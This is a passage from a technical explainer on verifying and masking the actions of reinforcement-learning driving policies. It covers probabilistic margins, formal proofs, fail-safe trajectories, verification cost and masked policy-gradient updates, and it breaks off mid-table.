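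An exhaustive check would follow every sequence of actions the vehicles could take. If three vehicles have four possible actions each, there are 64 combinations per time step and about 10¹⁸ sequences over ten steps. Isele and colleagues reduce this number by assuming that each driver carries out one high-level action, such as a turn, for the whole period. That leaves 64 combinations to follow through ten steps, or 640 checks. Considering only the most likely action of each vehicle reduces this to 30 checks. With these simplifications, the predicted drivers can hardly react to one another.

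Each high-level action is a probability distribution over movements, with an average path and a standard deviation σ that reflects the different ways of driving it. The verifier puts a safety margin of k standard deviations around the path. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, limits the chance that the vehicle leaves the margin to 1/k². Only deviations towards the ego vehicle matter, so Isele and colleagues halve this to 1/(2k²). Halving is valid if deviations in both directions are equally likely. Otherwise, the general one-sided limit is 1/(1 + k²), which is almost twice as large.

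They also assume that other drivers try to avoid a crash. In their example, a vehicle's position varies around the prediction with a standard deviation of 5 m, which combines standard deviations of 4 m from deliberate control and 3 m from random noise. The margin is three standard deviations, or 15 m. If the other driver moves 8 m away from danger, the noise has to exceed 23 m, about 7.7 of its standard deviations, before the vehicle leaves the margin. The upper limit on the probability of this is 0.85%. If the other driver didn't move away, the limit would be 1/18, or 5.6%, so most of the apparent safety in this example comes from the other driver. With m vehicles nearby, the limit is m times as large.

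The experiments used a simpler prediction than the theory. The verifier assumed that every vehicle kept a constant speed, and added an uncertainty that began at 2 m and grew with time. The team fitted this growth to measured prediction errors, aiming for a margin of six standard deviations. The verifier compared the predicted position of the ego vehicle with those of all other vehicles at each time step until the turn was complete, and masked any acceleration that led to an overlap. If every acceleration was masked, the car waited.

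Isele and colleagues trained each network on 20,000 simulated turns. They recorded no collisions while training one to keep its distance from other vehicles. After about 7,000 turns, this network rarely passed within 10 m of another vehicle. It often waited briefly in sparse traffic and moved at the first opportunity in dense traffic. A rule-based driver with a larger fixed margin performed much worse.

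Taken alone, zero collisions in 20,000 similar trials would imply a collision rate below about 1 in 6,700 with 95% confidence. That is much lower than the theoretical limit, which for six standard deviations is 1 in 72 per vehicle. But the result applies to simulated drivers, who follow a standard driver model and brake for the ego vehicle. Isele and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is weaker than others in the literature because it assumes that drivers follow a known distribution and do not behave adversarially. The constant-speed prediction also cannot represent a driver who might either turn off or continue straight.

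### How small risks add up

A limit on the risk of one decision guarantees little about a whole journey. If each decision has at most a δ chance of causing a violation, whatever happened before, the chance of making n decisions without a violation is at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. The chance of at least one violation can therefore be as high as 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ.

| Risk limit per decision | After 100 decisions | After 10,000 decisions | After 1,000,000 decisions |
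|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

A verifier that runs every 0.4 s checks 9,000 decisions per hour, so the middle column corresponds to little more than an hour of driving. These are upper limits. The actual risk may be far lower, because going outside a safety margin does not always cause a crash and consecutive decisions often concern the same danger, but the limit alone does not show how much lower.

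Chebyshev's inequality requires a very large margin when the risk limit is tight. To bring the risk from one vehicle down to 1 in 1,000,000, the margin would have to be 707 standard deviations, or more than 2 km if the noise has a standard deviation of 3 m. If the noise followed a normal distribution, fewer than five standard deviations would be enough, or about 14 m. The designer can choose a margin that is valid for almost any distribution but far too large to drive with, or a practical one that depends on how often very rare behaviour occurs. That frequency is hard to estimate because traffic recordings contain few examples of such behaviour.

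Probabilistic model checking looks further ahead than a single manoeuvre. It starts from a model that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. Software then computes p(s, a), the highest probability of reaching the goal without a collision if the car takes action a now and the safest available action at every later step:

p(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max p(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′ and the maximum over all actions a′ available there. The value is 0 after a collision and 1 at the goal. The mask allows an action if p(s, a) is at least a threshold λ. Bouton and colleagues (2019) used a probability threshold from model checking to mask a deep Q-network at city junctions, and Wang and Althoff list the result as a guarantee with a certain probability.

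Even with this kind of threshold, the collision risk over a whole journey can exceed 1 − λ. The calculation assumes that the car takes the safest action at every later step, but the policy may take any action that passes. With λ = 0.99, an action with a 0.9% collision risk passes if the car could be completely safe afterwards. A policy that takes such an action 100 times in a row has a total collision risk of about 60%. To limit the total, the system would also have to track the risk it has already taken. The probabilities must be accurate too, and for human drivers they can only be estimated.

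### Rules that come with a proof

A proof completed in advance can replace most of the calculation during driving. An expert writes down how the vehicle moves and when each action is permitted, then proves that no sequence of permitted actions can violate the safety condition. During driving, the verifier only has to check whether each action meets the conditions for being permitted. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* using the example of a train that must not pass a point e on the track.

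The train is at position x with speed v. At least once every T seconds, its controller chooses between braking at a rate B and accelerating at a rate A. Braking is always permitted. Accelerating is permitted only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e.

The left-hand side is the point where the train would stop if it accelerated for T seconds and then braked. At 30 m/s, with A and B both 1 m/s² and T = 1 s, the train needs 511 m of free track to accelerate for T seconds and then stop, and 450 m to stop if it brakes immediately.

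The proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and remains true after every permitted action. The invariant here is x + v²/(2B) ≤ e, which means that the train can still stop by e. Braking preserves it because the stopping point does not move while the train brakes. Accelerating preserves it because the train may accelerate only if it could still stop by e at the end of the interval. Since v²/(2B) is never negative, the invariant also implies x ≤ e, so the train never passes e, no matter how many decisions are made. When these conditions are used as a mask, at least one action is always available because the mask always allows braking.

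The same reasoning applies to adaptive cruise control if e is the point where the vehicle ahead would stop. In the motorway example, the leader is 90 m ahead at 30 m/s. If it braked fully at 8 m/s², it would stop about 146 m ahead of the ego vehicle's current position. The ego vehicle would need about 94 m to accelerate at 2 m/s² for 0.4 s and then brake to a stop at 8 m/s², so it may accelerate.

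The proof holds only if its equations are accurate. Fulton and Platzer's work on adaptive cruise control (2018, 2019) therefore uses two monitors. The controller monitor checks whether the proof permits the proposed action, and can fill in the mask. The model monitor checks whether the vehicle and its surroundings move as the equations predict. In the train example, a train that brakes from 30 m/s should be travelling at 29 m/s one second later. If it is still travelling at 29.4 m/s, its brakes achieve only 0.6 m/s², and it needs 750 m to stop instead of 450 m. The model monitor can detect the error, but only after the train has used the wrong value. Wang and Althoff accordingly list the 2018 system as safe when the model is accurate. They list a similar limit for Schmidt and colleagues (2021), whose proof for motorways, roundabouts and junctions applies to linearised equations of motion,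 which simplify how vehicles move.

An expert who does not know the exact braking rate can put a pessimistic value into the model, but then the vehicle is always overcautious. Feng and colleagues let the set of permitted actions expand as measurements reduce the uncertainty about the vehicle. In another version of the train example, the actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown. The shield uses a lower limit on θ and an upper limit on φ to calculate the braking rate the train can certainly achieve. Suppose the train commands 1 m/s² of braking, θ is at least 0.6 and φ is at most 0.1. The train will then brake at no less than 0.5 m/s² and needs at most 900 m to stop from 30 m/s. If measurements raise the limit on θ to 0.8 and lower the limit on φ to 0.05, the guaranteed braking rate rises to 0.75 m/s² and the maximum stopping distance falls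 to 600 m.

The method accepts only conditions that become more permissive as the limits tighten, so that better knowledge never makes a state that counted as safe count as unsafe. It can also handle quantities that vary along the route, such as the slope of the track. If the effect of the slope changes by at most k per metre, adding 50k to an upper limit established 50 m away gives an upper limit at the current position. But the measurements contain random noise, so the overall guarantee is probabilistic. An expert still has to write the model and complete the proofs, which is far easier for one train on a track than for a city junction.

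### Masks that a computer learns

Some traffic rules are hard to express as a sharp limit. Fuzzy logic lets a statement such as "the car behind is much faster" be true to a degree between zero and one. Rudolf and colleagues (2022) used it to mask lane changes that would overtake on the right or cut off faster traffic. According to *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, this made a policy learn faster on a motorway-merging benchmark. The mask restricted only lane changes, not speed, so it could not stop the car from hitting the vehicle ahead.

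A neural network can also learn to judge actions from examples. Mokhtari and Wagner (2021) trained one to predict collisions at junctions and used its output as a mask. Wang and Althoff list no guarantee for this method, because the prediction might be inaccurate.

A more recent approach combines exact rules with a learned description of the situation. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026) tested it on Sudoku and other puzzles in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one version of Sudoku, the program receives the board as an image of handwritten digits. The designer supplies the rules, such as the rule that a number may not appear twice in the same row. A neural network estimates which digits are on the board, and a logical structure rules out impossible descriptions, such as two numbers in the same cell. The program takes the most likely description that remains, checks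 each move against it and masks the moves that would break a rule.

This greatly reduced the number of mistakes during training. On the largest image-based Sudoku, the masked program broke a rule in 2.5% of training episodes, while an ordinary reinforcement-learning program did so in every episode. Across all 16 tasks, the masked program broke a rule in 0.1% to 6.1% of episodes. It made more mistakes early on, because the network learns to read the board from examples that include broken rules. Such examples are harmless in a puzzle but could be collisions in traffic.

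The Sudoku results also show why exact rules are not enough for a hard guarantee. If the network mistakes a 1 for a 7, the program applies the correct rules to a misread board. A driving mask could likewise apply a perfect distance rule to a lane wrongly classified as empty. No learned mask can guarantee that the actions it allows are safe in situations between or beyond the training examples.

More testing can reduce the uncertainty but not remove it. After N tests without a dangerous error, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/N, so showing a rate below 1 in 1,000,000 takes about three million tests. The result holds only for situations like those tested, and a policy trained with the mask may lead the car into different ones. For example, if the mask wrongly allows a risky shortcut that usually saves time, training rewards the policy for taking it, and the car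 encounters the error more often than the testers did.

A designer can still combine a learned mask with a hard guarantee by adding a verified fail-safe manoeuvre. *Provably Safe Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026), an advertisement for a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, describes such a framework. Its developers had tested it on abstract tasks by April 2026, and the student is to extend it to driving. The planned networks would mask actions that take the car off the road or too close to the vehicle ahead.

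In any such combination, the hard guarantee has to come from conventional verification. If the network wrongly approves a lane change, the car remains safe as long as the system confirms, before committing, that it can still carry out a verified fail-safe manoeuvre at every point along the way. If it cannot confirm this, it must carry out the fail-safe manoeuvre immediately, so that the network's mistake delays the car instead of causing a crash.

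### Masks that only speed up learning

Some masks remove actions that waste training time, even safe ones. In *Safety through Permissibility*, Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024) call an action non-permissible if it can never lead to the best possible result. They propose removing these actions along with the unsafe ones, which makes training safer and faster.

A safety mask may reject a safe action but must never allow an unsafe one. A mask that only speeds up learning can allow a useless action, which slightly lengthens training, but if it rejects the best action, the policy can never learn to use it. Politowicz and colleagues do not require the designer to list every unsafe action, because the agent can learn to avoid the rest from experience. This saves the designer work, but the agent has to take some risks before it learns to avoid the unlisted actions, so the guarantee covers only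 the listed ones.

*Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* tests a mask that prevents the policy from jerking the wheel from one side to the other. In the CARLA driving simulator, the policy chooses among 11 steering positions and two throttle settings, for 22 actions in total. The mask allows only steering positions within two steps of the current one, leaving at most ten actions. It depends only on the current steering position, so it does not check for collisions and allows the same actions on an empty road as with a lorry directly ahead.

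The paper compares this mask with the full list of actions and with a relative version, in which the policy chooses how far to turn the wheel from its current position. Learning speed here is the number of training steps each version needed to reach 60% of the highest average reward of any version. The last column of the table gives each version's total successes in 55 test drives over four types of route.

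| Version | Training steps to the target | Successful test drives |
|---|---|---|
| Full list of actions | 1.88 million | 35 of 55 |
| Steering mask | 2.75 million | 35 of 55 |
| Relative steering | 1.02 million | 43 of 55 |

With the steering mask, learning took almost 50% longer and the overall success rate did not rise. The car did drive more steadily, staying closer to the middle of its lane than with the full list of actions on three of the four route types and doing equally well on the fourth. The relative version learned fastest, but its advantage came mainly from redefining the actions, because it masked only adjustments beyond the steering limits. There were 11 test routes, and each version drove every route five times with a policy that always took its top-ranked action, so the 55 drives are probably not independent tests. A mask that leaves fewer actions therefore does not always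 speed up learning, and these results do not show whether a mask can prevent collisions.

Some filters protect against only one type of collision. *From Imitation to Exploration* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a driving system that adjusts each planned trajectory to avoid obstacles in the current laser scan. The paper calls this an action mask, although it corrects the trajectory after the policy has chosen it. The filter treats every obstacle as stationary and leaves the policy to learn to handle moving traffic. On 26 simulated routes, the car hit fixed scenery 0.02 times per kilometre, pedestrians 0.04 times and other vehicles 0.37 times. The difference between scenery and vehicles is consistent with what the filter checks, but these results do not prove that the filter caused it. Another system in the comparison, which had access to the simulator's internal data, hit scenery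 only 0.01 times per kilometre.

### Comparison of the verifiers

In this table, "no time limit" means that the guarantee lasts as long as the assumptions behind the verifier hold.

| Verifier | Prediction of other traffic | Guarantee | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-based verification | Every movement within physical limits and assumed traffic rules | No time limit | Rejects many safe actions in dense traffic |
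| Fixed distance threshold, as in *Lane Change Decision-Making through Deep Reinforcement Learning* | Others keep their speed and lane | None | Passes gaps that are too short when someone brakes |
| Safe braking distance, as in Mirchevska and colleagues | Physical limits and traffic rules | No time limit | Depends on the assumed braking and reaction time |
| Probabilistic prediction, as in Isele and colleagues | Most likely movement with a margin for error | Limited risk per manoeuvre | Risks add up, and drivers may not fit the distribution |
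| Model checking with a threshold, as in Bouton and colleagues | Transition probabilities in the model | Limited risk under the model | The policy can take the permitted risk repeatedly |
| Logical proof, as in Fulton and Platzer | No explicit prediction; equations of motion | No time limit | Detects an inaccurate model only afterwards |
| Adaptive proof, as in Feng and colleagues | Equations with limits estimated from measurements | Probabilistic | Needs an expert to write the model and complete the proofs |
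| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, as in Zhang and colleagues | The model's own rules of behaviour | None at junctions | Assumes that braking is always safe |
| Fuzzy rules, as in Rudolf and colleagues | Graded traffic rules | None | Leaves the choice of speed unmasked |
| Learned mask, as in Han and colleagues | None; tested on puzzles | None | Can apply the right rule to the wrong situation |
| Steering mask, as in *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* | None | None | Ignores obstacles |

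## Building the mask and acting when no action passes

The city verifier returns separate verdicts for the lane and the junction, and each verdict applies to a manoeuvre paired with one way of ending it safely. The policy needs a single list of ones and zeros, so the city system that Krasowski and colleagues built in 2022 combines the verdicts into that form. It also has a fallback for when every regular action fails verification.

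### From 64 actions to one mask

The city system has 63 regular actions, each combining one of three lane choices, one of three directions at the next junction and one of seven accelerations (0, ±1, ±2 or ±4 m/s²). The 64th action is to follow the fail-safe trajectory stored at the previous check.

A neural network has a fixed number of outputs, so the list keeps the same length at every junction. If a junction offers only two directions, the first direction value stands for the leftmost one, the second for the other, and the third has no meaning. The same value can mean "turn left" at one junction and "straight on" at the next. The list covers junctions with up to four arms, and larger ones would need more values.

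The following pseudocode builds the mask and acts on it:

```
lane_safe = {}      junction_safe = {}

for each of the 63 regular actions a:
    skip a if its target lane does not exist
    skip a if the junction does not permit its direction
    skip a if it would start something new during a lane change
    for each fail-safe manoeuvre f (brake; clear the junction, then brake):
        path = 0.4 s of a, followed by f
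        if path passes the lane test:      add (a, f) to lane_safe
        if path passes the junction test:  add (a, f) to junction_safe

passed = pairs that are in both lane_safe and junction_safe
mask[a] = 1 if passed contains a with at least one f, otherwise 0
mask[fail-safe action] = 1

if passed is empty:
    follow the stored fail-safe trajectory
else:
    the policy picks an action whose mask entry is 1
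    if it picks a regular action a:
        drive a and store its f as the new fail-safe trajectory
    else:
        follow the stored fail-safe trajectory
```

Dropping meaningless actions takes almost no time and can shorten the list considerably. For example, a car in the right-hand lane of a two-lane road, approaching a junction where it may go straight or turn right, has two lane choices, two directions and seven accelerations. That leaves 28 of the 63 actions to verify.

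The next step is easy to get wrong because the software has to match pairs, not just actions. Suppose the ego vehicle is 4.5 m long and approaches a junction at 6 m/s. It has one lane and may only go straight on, so seven actions remain. The conflict zone, where crossing traffic could be, begins 4 m ahead of the front bumper and is 3 m long. A crossing vehicle could reach it in 1.35 s at the earliest. On the far side, another car has stopped 23 m ahead of the ego vehicle. Both fail-safe manoeuvres use the full 8 m/s².

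In this simplified example, braking always passes the lane test, and it passes the junction test if the car stops within 4 m. Clearing the junction passes the junction test if it takes less than 1.35 s, and it passes the lane test if the car then stops within 23 m.

| Acceleration (m/s²) | Distance to stop if the car brakes | Time to clear the zone | Distance to stop after clearing it | Fail-safe that passes both tests | Mask |
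|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 3.3 m | 1.48 s | 22.1 m | Brake | 1 |
| −2 | 3.9 m | 1.40 s | 22.5 m | Brake | 1 |
| −1 | 4.3 m | 1.37 s | 22.6 m | None | 0 |
| 0 | 4.7 m | 1.33 s | 22.9 m | Clear the junction | 1 |
| +1 | 5.0 m | 1.30 s | 23.1 m | None | 0 |
| +2 | 5.5 m | 1.27 s | 23.3 m | None | 0 |
| +4 | 6.3 m | 1.21 s | 23.9 m | None | 0 |

The three positive accelerations pass the lane test when followed by braking and the junction test when followed by clearing, but neither fail-safe manoeuvre passes both tests. If the software reduced each test to a single pass or fail for each action before combining them, it would wrongly allow all three. Gentle braking also fails, because the car would be too fast to stop before the zone and too slow to clear it in time. A mask can therefore allow firm braking and constant speed while rejecting gentle braking.

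### When the next check has to be ready

The city simulation advances in steps of 0.04 s, and a regular action lasts ten steps, or 0.4 s. The verifier normally starts a new check after nine steps, so that it has one step left before the action ends. It can start earlier when a lane change ends or the roads open to the car change, because the old mask may no longer match the available actions.

Krasowski and colleagues start the check early because a real car keeps moving while its computer calculates. In a real car, the new trajectory would also have to begin where the car will be when the calculation ends. At 14 m/s, about the usual speed limit in a town, the car covers more than half a metre in one step.

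If the result arrives late, the car can treat the delay as an empty mask and begin the stored fail-safe trajectory. It remains safe but drives less smoothly, losing about 0.3 m/s of speed for each step of delay under full braking. *SanDRA*, which verifies driving actions suggested by a large language model, also uses its fail-safe trajectory when the model responds too late or the connection to it fails.

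The simulations did not test how well this would work under time pressure. Krasowski acknowledges that the approaches assume instantaneous computation and suggests extending them to anytime verification, which can return a usable result whenever it has to stop. A mask suits this well because the software could set every regular action to zero at first and change an entry to one only when that action passes. If time ran out, the unchecked actions would stay at zero, so the mask would be just as safe but might block some actions that would have passed.

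Lane changes take longer than 0.4 s. The 2020 motorway system requires the car to finish any lane change it starts, but the city system checks again during the change and can abort it.

If the car can abort a lane change, it can start more of them, including some it cannot finish. In the motorway example, the left change failed with a commitment of 2 s because of the faster car behind. With a commitment of 0.4 s, it would pass the first check, because that car needs a gap of 29 m and would still have 33 m. But the gap keeps shrinking, so a later check would fail and the ego vehicle would have to begin its fail-safe manoeuvre partway across. The policy therefore has to learn which lane changes are worth starting.

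### What the car does when nothing passes

Masking alone cannot keep a car safe when no regular action passes the safety check, so the motorway system switches to an adaptive cruise controller. Its designers have proved that it always keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Krasowski and colleagues list this controller as a fourth action alongside the two lane changes and staying in lane, but the system activates it only as a fallback.

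The controller responds to what the vehicle ahead actually does, so it brakes only as hard as necessary and the car can keep moving with the traffic. The handover works because every approved action ends in a state from which the car could brake safely. The controller must be able to brake at least as hard as the verifier assumed, or the car may not be able to brake safely from that state.

Following the vehicle ahead doesn't help if the danger comes from the side, so the city system uses a stored trajectory. Whenever the car starts a regular action, it stores the fail-safe manoeuvre that was verified with it. If the next mask is empty, the car follows that manoeuvre without further calculation. This also works at junctions, where the right response may be to accelerate.

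The disadvantage is a rougher drive. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² for 0.4 s loses 3.2 m/s (more than 11 km/h) before the next regular check can return control to the policy. If every later check fails too, the car stops in the road. Krasowski and colleagues also point out that their fail-safe planner is optimised for comfort, which limits how abruptly it can react when a human driver breaks the rules. They suggest using a more capable planner.

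Adding traffic rules to the verifier can leave no action that passes. *SanDRA* describes a car approaching a German junction with traffic lights at 7.7 m/s. The language model suggested three actions: moving to the right lane while accelerating, moving there at a steady speed, or slowing down in the current lane. The verifier rejected both lane changes because of possible collisions and approved slowing down. It then repeated the check with three traffic rules: keep a safe distance, do not brake abruptly without reason, and obey the speed limit. This time slowing down also failed, because if the vehicle ahead braked suddenly, the car could not keep a safe distance without braking abruptly itself.

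The fail-safe trajectory brought the car to a standstill. This did not violate the braking rule, because the formal version of the rule allows abrupt braking for a fail-safe manoeuvre. Without that exception, the car would have had no rule-compliant response.

### Why an approved action needs a safe continuation

The stored trajectory supports a proof by induction that the car always has a safe way to continue:

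1. At the start, the car has a fail-safe trajectory that avoids every position other road users could lawfully occupy and ends in a state that remains safe.
2. If at least one regular action passes the next check, the car drives the verified path of the action it picks and stores the fail-safe manoeuvre attached to it.
3. If no regular action passes, the car follows the trajectory it already has.

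In both cases, the car has a valid fail-safe trajectory when the next check begins, so the same reasoning applies again. The third step requires the old trajectory to still be safe after traffic has moved. It is, because the earlier prediction contained every lawful movement, and other road users' movements since then can only rule out some of those possibilities.

In the junction example, suppose the policy chooses constant speed. After 0.4 s, the front bumper is 1.6 m from the conflict zone. If the crossing vehicle has approached as fast as it could, it may arrive in another 0.95 s. Every regular action now fails. Even the strongest regular acceleration, 4 m/s² for 0.4 s followed by the fail-safe manoeuvre, would need 1.03 s to clear the zone. The stored trajectory accelerates at 8 m/s² immediately and needs only 0.93 s. The mask can therefore be empty while the car still has a safe option,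 because the mask covers only options that begin with a regular action.

Now suppose the verifier checks only the first 0.4 s of each action. It would approve slowing down at 1 m/s², because the car doesn't reach the conflict zone in that time. But afterwards neither fail-safe manoeuvre would be safe. The car would need 1.96 m to stop and have only 1.68 m, and it would need 0.97 s to clear the zone when the crossing vehicle could arrive in 0.95 s. The car also couldn't fall back on its previous trajectory, because that trajectory started from a position and speed the car no longer has. The second step of the proof would fail because the verifier had approved an action without a safe continuation.

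Krasowski and colleagues excluded scenarios in which the ego vehicle did not start in an invariably safe state. They also excluded those in which another vehicle appeared close to it during the first planning cycle, because the first check could not have included that vehicle. These exclusions are reasonable for testing the proof. On the road, a similar rule would keep the automated system off until it had found a fail-safe trajectory.

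The proof holds even when no regular action passes every check, because the stored trajectory always provides a verified way to continue. In their survey of provably safe methods, Krasowski and colleagues make an exception for the last state of a finite episode, which only has to be safe itself. That is acceptable in a simulation that ends there, but a real car still has to stop safely at the end of its journey.

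### What the checks cost

The computation needed to build a mask grows in proportion to the number of actions, as Krasowski and colleagues note in their survey. A method that replaces an unsafe action with a fixed fail-safe manoeuvre can check only one action, however many there are. In the city system, the number of actions is the product of the number of options for each part of an action, so one extra option adds several checks. Two more accelerations, for example, would raise the number of regular actions from 63 to 81.

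With two fail-safe manoeuvres, 63 actions give up to 126 trajectories. Checking them one after another within a single 0.04 s step would leave about 0.3 ms to plan and check each one. If only seven actions remained after the first filter, there would be 14 trajectories and almost 3 ms for each. The checks do not depend on one another, so a computer could also run several at once. However, if the filter left only one or two actions, the policy could not try the others and learn which action is best.

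In the motorway study by Krasowski and colleagues, an average training step took 5.46 s with the safety layer, almost 49 times as long as the 0.112 s it took without it. They attribute the difference mainly to the number of trajectories. To build the mask, the software must generate trajectories for all possible actions and compare each with the predicted traffic, whereas without the safety layer it generates only the trajectory for the chosen action.

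Each training step took 49 times as long with the safety layer, but total training time rose by a factor of only 16, because the agents with the layer needed one million steps and the others needed three million. Run one after another, a million steps of 5.46 s would take 63 days. The team chose its learning algorithm partly because it can run on several processors at once.

The city agents were much faster. Training one for 500,000 steps took about 24 hours on a single processor thread, an average of 0.17 s per step including simulation and learning. The comparison with the motorway study is rough because the tasks and implementations differ. Krasowski and colleagues still consider the Python program too slow for a real car and suggest rewriting it in C++.

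### Faster verifiers

A verifier can save time by stopping at the first action that passes. In *SanDRA*, a language model ranks only three of the 12 possible combinations of speed and lane choices for the verifier to check. In tests on 800 recorded city scenarios, at least one of the three passed in 99.8% of cases on average. These tests used the recorded movements of other vehicles and left out the traffic rules, so a verifier that covers everything other vehicles could lawfully do would probably reject more actions. Computation time also remains a problem. The paper's comparison with exhaustive checking leaves out runs of more than 30 s, which suggests that some were far too slow for a moving car.

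A trained policy that always takes its highest-rated allowed action could also stop checking early. Checking actions from highest-rated to lowest and stopping at the first one that passes gives the same choice as building the whole mask. This saves no checks when every action fails, and a policy that selects actions at random during training may still need the complete mask.

Another approach replaces part of the calculation with a neural network. In *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator*, Fan, He and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict which states a vehicle could reach in the next time step, using one million examples from a conventional verification tool. In tests with a single vehicle, the network took 0.1 s per step, compared with 10.3 s for the conventional tool.

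The network is faster but loses the hard guarantee. On average, its prediction covered 98.6% of the positions in the conventional result after one step and 95.1% after five. The missing positions lie at the edges of the predicted area, and a worst-case check needs them. The final verdicts agreed in all 200 random tests with one or two vehicles, but this result is compatible with an error rate of up to 1.5%. Fan and colleagues acknowledge a small probability of wrong verdicts.

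The fallback in their two-vehicle test does not meet the requirements of the induction argument either. If the verifier rejects a control signal, the car brakes at 3 m/s² without a separate check that braking is safe. The car would need 2.7 s to stop from 8 m/s, the highest starting speed in the tests, but the verification covers only 1 s.

The network may not be faster than verifiers designed for driving. It is a hundred times faster than a general-purpose tool that needs about ten seconds per step, but SPOT predicted two seconds of surrounding traffic in about 10 ms on the road. At 0.1 s per step, processing five steps for each of 63 actions one after another would take the network more than 30 s. Neural networks can process many cases together, so a well-designed mask could be much faster.

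Software can also do most of the computation before the car drives. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield for a simulated motorway made of decision trees, which are sequences of questions about the current situation. One question is whether the car has enough room to slow down to the speed of the vehicle ahead. The main tree has just under 70 nodes, and computing the shield took less than 50 s. While the car drives, the software only has to answer the questions along one branch to find the allowed actions.

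Such a shield must include everything that affects the result of an action. In this simulator, the car's speed after a lane change also depends on its previous action, so the model had to record that action. Real traffic has far more possible states. If each of six surrounding vehicles had only ten possible distances and ten possible speeds, there would be 10¹² combinations. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that computing the safe actions in advance can work for discrete states but is often infeasible when positions and speeds vary continuously.

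## How the policy samples and learns over the allowed actions

A finished mask affects the policy both when it picks an action and when it learns from the result. Applying the mask to the choice of action takes one extra line of code. The learning step is easier to get wrong, and the 2020 motorway paper makes a claim about it that does not hold in general.

### From scores to probabilities

The policy network gives each action a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

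π(a | s) = exp(lₐ) / Σ exp(l_b),

where lₐ is the logit of action a and the sum runs over all actions b. Suppose the logits in the motorway example are 2.0 for changing left, 1.0 for keeping the lane and 0.5 for changing right. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.65, which add up to 11.76, so the policy would change left with a probability of 7.39/11.76, or 0.63.

The mask replaces the logit of each blocked action with a large negative number before the softmax. Huang and Ontañón suggest −10⁸, whose exponential is so small that a computer rounds it to zero. Only "keep" and "right" then contribute to the sum, which falls to 4.37.

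| Action | Logit | Probability without the mask | Logit with the mask | Probability with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change left | 2.0 | 0.63 | −10⁸ | 0 |
| Keep the lane | 1.0 | 0.23 | 1.0 | 0.62 |
| Change right | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.5 | 0.38 |

"Keep" remains about 1.6 times as likely as "right" because the mask does not change their logits. Dividing each allowed action's unmasked probability by Z, the total probability that the unmasked policy gives to the allowed actions (0.37 here), gives the same result.

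The motorway system instead adds random noise to each action's score and takes the action with the highest total. The mask sets the totals of blocked actions to minus infinity. Krasowski and colleagues use Gumbel noise, with which the system samples each action with exactly its softmax probability, so the car still chooses "keep" 62% of the time.

The replacement number has to be negative enough to reduce the probability of a masked action to zero. With −20, the left change would keep a probability of about one in two billion, which is harmless in a game but too high for a hard guarantee. If the mask allows no action, all three logits are an equal −10⁸, and the softmax gives each unsafe action a probability of one third. The software must therefore check for an empty mask before it samples, or keep one entry permanently at one, as the city system does for its fail-safe action.

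### What the policy learns from one decision

Policy-gradient methods adjust the network to make a chosen action more likely if the result was better than expected and less likely if it was worse. The adjustment follows the gradient of the logarithm of the action's probability, which measures how much each logit influences that probability. For a softmax, the gradient's entry for the chosen action is one minus its probability, and the entry for every other action is the negative of that action's probability.

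Suppose the car keeps its lane and this works out well. The two versions of the policy would then adjust the logits in these proportions:

| Logit | Gradient without the mask | Gradient with the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Change left | −0.63 | 0 |
| Keep the lane | +0.77 | +0.38 |
| Change right | −0.14 | −0.38 |

Without the mask, the update raises the probability of "keep" mainly by lowering that of "left", even though the car could not have changed lanes to the left. With the mask, the update shifts probability between "keep" and "right", the two actions that were available.

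The gradient for "left" is zero because a constant replaces the original logit, so changing that logit has no effect on the output. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) notes that, as a side effect, training lowers the logit of an allowed action that turns out badly but leaves a blocked action's logit unchanged. A driving policy can therefore keep giving its highest logit to a left lane change in exactly those situations where the change is dangerous, though this does no harm as long as the mask is in place.

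Huang and Ontañón prove that training remains mathematically valid when the mask changes the action probabilities from outside the network. The policy gradient theorem, the standard result behind these methods, requires the action probabilities to be differentiable functions of the network's weights. In any given state, the mask either leaves each logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, and so is the softmax that follows. The masked probabilities therefore meet the requirement, and the gradient in the right-hand column is a true policy gradient for the masked policy.

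The proof requires that the mask not depend on the weights being trained, a condition that *ZeroCode* (2026), a paper on designing error-correcting codes, states explicitly. The motorway and city verifiers meet this condition because they work from positions, speeds and the road layout. A learned mask that shares weights with the policy would violate it, because a small change in the weights could flip a mask entry and the gradient would not account for the jump. The proof covers only the direction of each update, so training can still end in a mediocre policy. At best, it reaches the best policy that the mask permits.

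### Masks, penalties and half-applied masks

Huang and Ontañón tested masking in µRTS, a simplified strategy game. The program controls a base and a worker. It earns a point each time the worker harvests a resource and another when the worker brings it home. To give an order, the program must choose the square of the unit it wants to command. Usually only two squares contain such a unit, so a randomly chosen square is valid 12.5% of the time on a 4 × 4 map and 0.35% of the time on a 24 × 24 map.

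They compared an ordinary mask with penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for each invalid order. They also tried naive masking, in which the program samples with the mask but updates the network with the unmasked gradient. Finally, they trained programs with the mask and ran them without it. The table gives the average final score over four training runs of 500,000 steps each.

| Map | Mask | Best of the four penalties | Naive masking | Mask removed after training |
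|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 59.6 | 33.5 |
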